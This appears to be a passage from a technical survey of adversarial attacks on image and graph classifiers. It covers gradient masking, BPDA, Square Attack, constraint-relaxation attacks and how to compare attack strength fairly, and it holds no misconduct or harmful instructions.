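Limiting the search to a fixed set of edges can weaken an attack more than searching a block of edges that keeps changing. SGA, an earlier attack on single nodes, considers only edges within a subgraph and computes its changes on a simplified surrogate network. On the large citation graph, with the number of changes equal to a quarter of the node's edges, SGA succeeded on 58% of nodes in a standard network and PR-BCD on 92%. When the target was the simplified network itself, SGA succeeded on 83% and PR-BCD on 91%. Most of the gap on the standard network therefore seems to come from the surrogate, but the gap on the simplified network is consistent with Geisler and colleagues' suggestion that the subgraph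 excludes useful edges.

Later papers have used PR-BCD to test other models. *TrustGLM* (2025) applied it to language models that process graphs, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes both versions that adapt to a defended model and versions that do not. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) lists a related method, LRBCD, that adds local constraints.

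*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the method to graphs in which two nodes can share several edges, just as two bank accounts can share several transactions. A full search would need a parameter for every combination of edge and node. The attack instead samples a block of edges and, for each edge, a small set of nodes it could move that edge to. The block's size doesn't depend on the graph's size, and the attack replaces part of the block to avoid overfitting to the edges it sampled first.

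## When gradients mislead and a larger search space works better

On a small enough image classifier, a program called a verifier can find the smallest adversarial perturbation that exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz et al., 2017) compared these exact minima with the results of the CW attack. The attack usually came close, but on some images following the gradient produced a much larger perturbation than necessary. Narrowing the search around such a gradient makes the error harder to correct. Gradients are far more misleading on some models, and an attacker may then do better with a wider search or without gradients. On a graph with millions of nodes, however, nobody can check how much stronger an attack would be if it searched every possible edge.

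### How far the CW attack is from the true minimum

Given a network of ReLU units and a distance, the verifier Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. Carlini and colleagues started from the size of the CW attack's perturbation and used Reluplex to repeatedly halve the range in which the smallest adversarial perturbation's size could lie, until the range was 0.001 wide. This takes so much computation that they used an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, which classified 97% of images correctly. They attacked ten images, with each of the nine wrong digits as a target, on this network and on an adversarially trained version of it.

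| Network and norm | Runs finished | CW attack, mean distortion | True minimum, mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On the standard network under ℓ1, Reluplex finished only six runs, too few to draw a conclusion. The averages leave out the runs that timed out, and the gap on those runs could be larger or smaller.

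In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best result of the iterative attack. These large gaps tended to involve the same images. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true ℓ∞ minima were 21% to 47% lower, depending on the target digit. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the true minimum for most of the targets, then settled in a worse local minimum.

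Carlini and colleagues then took a small step from the original image towards the known minimum and restarted gradient descent from there, and it reached the minimum. Small steps in random directions did not help much. The best perturbation was therefore easy to reach from the right starting point, but the gradient at the original image led elsewhere. An attacker can't use this method because it requires already knowing the minimum.

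The CW attack could search the full space and still missed these minima, so a large search space doesn't guarantee success. But an attack that uses the first gradient to restrict its search is less likely to recover if that gradient is misleading. The gradient-scaled attack of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues may barely change a pixel that matters only later in the search, and a subspace built from g at the original image can exclude the right direction completely.

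Exact tests are still limited to small problems. Some verifiers reduce computation by enlarging the set of permitted perturbations until the problem is easy to solve. An attacker can do at least as well in the larger set as in the original, so the best result there bounds what any permitted attack could achieve. For attacks on a patch of the image, *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.34% between the bound and the exact value over 50 MNIST images.

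### Models that mask their gradients

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways defences cause this. A step such as rounding can shatter the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. A defence that randomly alters the image or the network produces a different gradient each time. A very long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. Nine defences at one 2018 conference were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven of them relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

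The earlier two-pixel example, with w = (3, 4) and a margin of 5, shows how masking affects a restricted attack. Suppose a defence rounds the second pixel to the nearest 0.01. The smallest adversarial perturbation hardly changes and still has an ℓ2 length of about 1. But the second pixel's derivative is now zero almost everywhere, so the gradient is (3, 0). An attack that chooses pixels by gradient will change only the first pixel, which requires a distortion of at least 1.67. If distortion is limited to 1.5, this attack fails and the image looks safe.

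A full-space PGD attack that starts at the original image makes the same mistake. If it starts from random points instead, the second pixel will already be shifted in a useful direction at some of them, and the attack can succeed from there by changing the first pixel. The gradient-scaled attack can't move the second pixel because that pixel's gradient is zero.

Random defences cause a similar problem. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. They averaged ten gradients at every step and reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. An attack that computes g once and reuses it would keep that computation's random error throughout the run.

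The clearest measured case is thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding has no useful derivative. Its designers tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack they had written for such codes. Using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding to compute the model's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.031.

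| Defence | Designers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which had no encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same limit. The encoding therefore made adversarial training less effective, because the model that used it had trained against a weak attack.

BPDA widens the set of directions that the attack can use. For defences with vanishing gradients, Athalye and colleagues also describe a change of variables that narrows the search. The attacker writes the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and optimises z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the defence. Because this restriction comes from knowledge of how the defence works, it avoids the distortion that masking causes in restrictions built from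 the model's own gradients.

Gradient masking still occurs in newer defences. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) found that this defence severely masks gradients. Standard techniques for attacking such defences reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An earlier version of the report overstated the drop because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than allowed.

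### Checks that expose masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no distortion limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown one of these signs in its designers' tests. Perturbations computed on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

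A restricted attack can produce some of these signs even on a model with good gradients. For example, if V contains no adversarial perturbation of any size, the attack will fail even with no distortion limit. The signs are therefore evidence of masking only if the attacker has also tested the full space.

A gradient-free attack is a good check on gradient-based attacks, as Sparse-RS was for sparse attacks. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a gradient-free attack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. The attack changes one randomly placed square of the perturbation at a time and keeps the change only if the model's scores move closer to an error. The paper tested it on the MNIST models that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, but with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries.

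| Attack | Uses the model's gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | Yes | 69.2% |
| PGD, 10 starts | Yes | 51.3% |
| PGD, 100 starts | Yes | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | No | 94.9% |
| Bandits | No | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | No | 2.4% |

Someone who ran only PGD would conclude that the model resists attacks on at least a third of the images. Mądry and colleagues' evidence that PGD misses little came from ℓ∞ attacks, where Square Attack also offered little improvement. At a limit of 0.3, it left an accuracy of 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. A gradient attack can evidently be reliable under one norm and fail under another on the same kind of model.

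SignHunter's 94.9% shows how much restricting the search can weaken an attack, even without gradients. Its ℓ2 version considers only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount. With 784 pixels and an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, that amount is 2.5/28, or about 0.09. The models had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so SignHunter searched only among perturbations that they already handled well.

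Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every case of masking. A verifier can settle the question for small networks. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both of Carlini and colleagues' networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum ℓ∞ distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, so most of the robustness was real, though the minimum fell in seven of those cases.

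### Temporarily widening the distortion limit

An attack can also search a larger space by breaking its own distortion limit for a while. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, do this in their Constraint Relaxation Attack. It first runs PGD and uses the model's output at the end point to choose the most promising wrong classes. For each of these, it runs up to 150 iterations in five blocks of 30, with a step size α that is ε/2 in the first block and halves with each new one. Each block works as follows:

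1. For ten iterations, take gradient-sign steps with the limit widened to ε + α.
2. For the next ten, return to the limit ε.
3. For one iteration, tighten the limit to ε − α, which pulls the perturbation inwards and acts as a partial restart.
4. Continue with the limit ε for the remaining nine.

With ε = 8/255, the limits in the first block are 12/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 8/255. After every iteration, the attack clips a copy of the perturbation to the original limit and tests it. The attack stops as soon as a clipped copy succeeds, so every adversarial example it returns satisfies the original limit.

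Pan and colleagues compared the new attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of two adaptive versions of PGD, Square Attack, and an attack that minimises distortion. They tested 105 robust models from RobustBench under ℓ∞. The new attack had a higher success rate on 95 of them and needed, on average, 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The following results are for two CIFAR-10 networks and include the stronger adaptive PGD attack by itself.

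| Attack | Cui's network: accuracy left | Forward, backward passes | Wang's network: accuracy left | Forward, backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 67.73% | 5,344, 1,322 | 67.31% | 5,338, 1,322 |
| Stronger adaptive PGD alone | 67.78% | 649, 642 | 67.35% | 646, 639 |
| Constraint Relaxation Attack | 67.55% | 104, 62 | 67.21% | 118, 72 |

The differences in accuracy are small, at 18 and 10 of the 10,000 test images, but they are not just luck. On Cui's network, Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack with 100 random seeds on the 18 images that only their attack had solved, and AutoAttack still failed on ten of them with every seed.

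Much of the Constraint Relaxation Attack's reduction in computation comes from using AutoAttack as the baseline. Square Attack accounts for most of AutoAttack's forward passes, and AutoAttack includes it mainly in case a model masks its gradients. The stronger adaptive PGD attack came within 0.05 percentage points of AutoAttack without using Square Attack. The Constraint Relaxation Attack needed about seven or eight times fewer passes in total than that PGD attack, which is still a large reduction. But it follows gradients throughout, so it would probably do badly on a model that masks them.

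Pan and colleagues also ran the attack with the limit fixed at ε. On six models, the remaining accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 percentage points, which eliminated the attack's advantage over AutoAttack. Changing the limit therefore seems to explain the higher success rate, while most of the speed must come from other parts of the attack, such as the choice of target classes and early stopping. Fixing the limit apparently removed both the tightening and the widening, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes.

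Temporarily widening the limit changes the path an attack takes but, like narrowing, can't create new adversarial examples within the original limit. In a PGD run under ℓ∞, many entries of the perturbation soon reach +ε or −ε, and clipping stops them from going further. A wider limit lets them move to a point where the model's gradient is different, which may push the other entries in new directions. When the limit returns to ε, the entries that went past it return to their earlier values, but the others can keep their new ones. The perturbation may then be in a region that the attack could not have reached by always improving the loss within the original limit.

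Pan and colleagues also argue that widening multiplies the volume of the search space. With α = ε/2 and the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 10⁵⁴¹. But nearly all of the widened space lies outside the permitted limit, so the extra volume is not an advantage by itself. The wider search has to lead to a useful perturbation within the limit, and the iterations at the original limit give the attack time to adjust. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares similar alternatives for ℓ1 attacks with a cap on each entry. According to that paper, searching inside the cap lets the attack redistribute the change among entries, which clipping a finished perturbation does not do.

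### Designing a fair comparison

A full-space attack may do worse than a restricted one only because it had less computation or worse settings, so a fair comparison has to rule out these causes.

Both attacks should have the same number of forward and backward passes. Counting iterations isn't enough, because some attacks use several passes per iteration or restart many times. In the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, one library ran an adaptive PGD attack with five random starts instead of one. The attack used up its passes before it could try smaller distortion limits, and its ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26%. The count should also include any gradients computed in advance to build a subspace. Each attack should return the best perturbation it found, which isn't always the last.

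Both attacks also need equally careful tuning, on images that the final test doesn't use. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on an MNIST model trained with logit squeezing and compared that model with an adversarially trained one. Logit squeezing is a defence that turned out to distort the loss around each image.

| PGD settings | Accuracy left, logit squeezing | Accuracy left, adversarial training |
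|---|---|---|
| Default, 40 small steps | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| Tuned, 200 larger steps | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| Tuned, 10,000 random starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

A new attack that left 35% on the first model would look twice as strong as default PGD but barely better than tuned PGD.

Even with computation and tuning matched, a restricted attack could still outperform an unrestricted one either because it has fewer dimensions to search or because its directions are unusually good. Comparing it with a random restriction of the same size can distinguish these explanations, as the equal-sized frequency masks did for smooth perturbations. For a 32-dimensional subspace built from gradients, the control is a random 32-dimensional subspace. Gradient scaling doesn't remove dimensions, so it needs a different control, such as shuffling the sizes |gᵢ| among the pixels while keeping each pixel's sign. If the attack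 works equally well after shuffling, the gain doesn't depend on which pixels have large gradients.

The results must cover all the inputs, including those on which an attack fails. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two attacks try to find small perturbations of the same five images.

| Image | Full-space attack | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
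| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | failed |
| 5 | 2.4 | failed |
| Mean over successes | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The restricted attack is worse on every image, yet its mean distortion is 42% lower because the mean excludes the two hardest images, on which it fails. On the three images that both attacks solved, the mean is 0.6 for the full-space attack and 0.7 for the restricted one, which matches the per-image results.

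Averaging queries only over successful attacks has caused the same reversal in practice. In *Square Attack*'s tests on Inception v3 with an ℓ2 limit, an attack called SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

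Comparing only shared successes gives the right order but ignores the failures. A better method is to plot, for every distortion limit ε, the share of all inputs on which the attack succeeds within that limit. A failure counts as infinite distortion, so it stays in the total but is never counted as a success. The success rates in the invented example are as follows:

| Distortion limit | Full-space attack | Restricted attack |
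|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |

The attacks look equal at a limit of 1, so a test at only that limit would miss the difference. The area between the curve and 100%, up to some largest limit ε₀, equals the mean distortion over all inputs, with each distortion capped at ε₀. With ε₀ = 3, this mean is 1.2 for the full-space attack and 1.62 for the restricted one. The cap keeps the hard images in the average without giving them an infinite value.

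*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of a single limit also affects comparisons between models. When they varied AutoAttack's ℓ2 limit on 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved at least five places in the ranking. They score attacks and defences by the areas under whole curves rather than at a single limit.

On networks too large for a verifier, Scionis and colleagues use the best result from a pool of attacks in place of the exact minimum, as Cinà and colleagues did. All seven attacks in the newer pool follow gradients, so gradient masking could mislead them all. Adding a gradient-free attack would guard against that. To test narrowing, the pool could be run once in the full space and once inside V. This would give separate estimates of how much the restriction raises the minimum and how far each attack's result exceeds the minimum in the space it searches.

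The comparison also needs several search budgets. Scionis and colleagues report results at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, divided among the attacks in the pool, which shows whether more computation still helps. If a restricted attack's lead shrinks as the budget grows, as the gradient-scaled attack's lead over CW did, the restriction mainly saves time. If the full-space attack overtakes it, the restriction has excluded better perturbations. If the full-space attack stays behind at every budget, it may be stuck in poor local minima or misled by masked gradients. Random starts and a gradient-free attack can help reveal these problems.
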